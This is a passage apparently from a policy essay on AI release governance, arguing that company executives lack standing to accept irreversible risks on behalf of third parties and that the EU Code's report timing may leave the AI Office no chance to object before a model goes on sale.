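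The authority to accept the residual risk is also weak, in a different way. The companies name the person who accepts it, and OpenAI's framework is unusually explicit about this. But a chief executive can properly accept risks on behalf of shareholders, and perhaps of customers who have read the terms. People who never used a model but could be irreversibly harmed by it have no representative in the decision unless a public body takes part before the release. A developer that follows the EU Code has to give the AI Office its report by the day the model goes on sale, which may leave the office no time to object beforehand.
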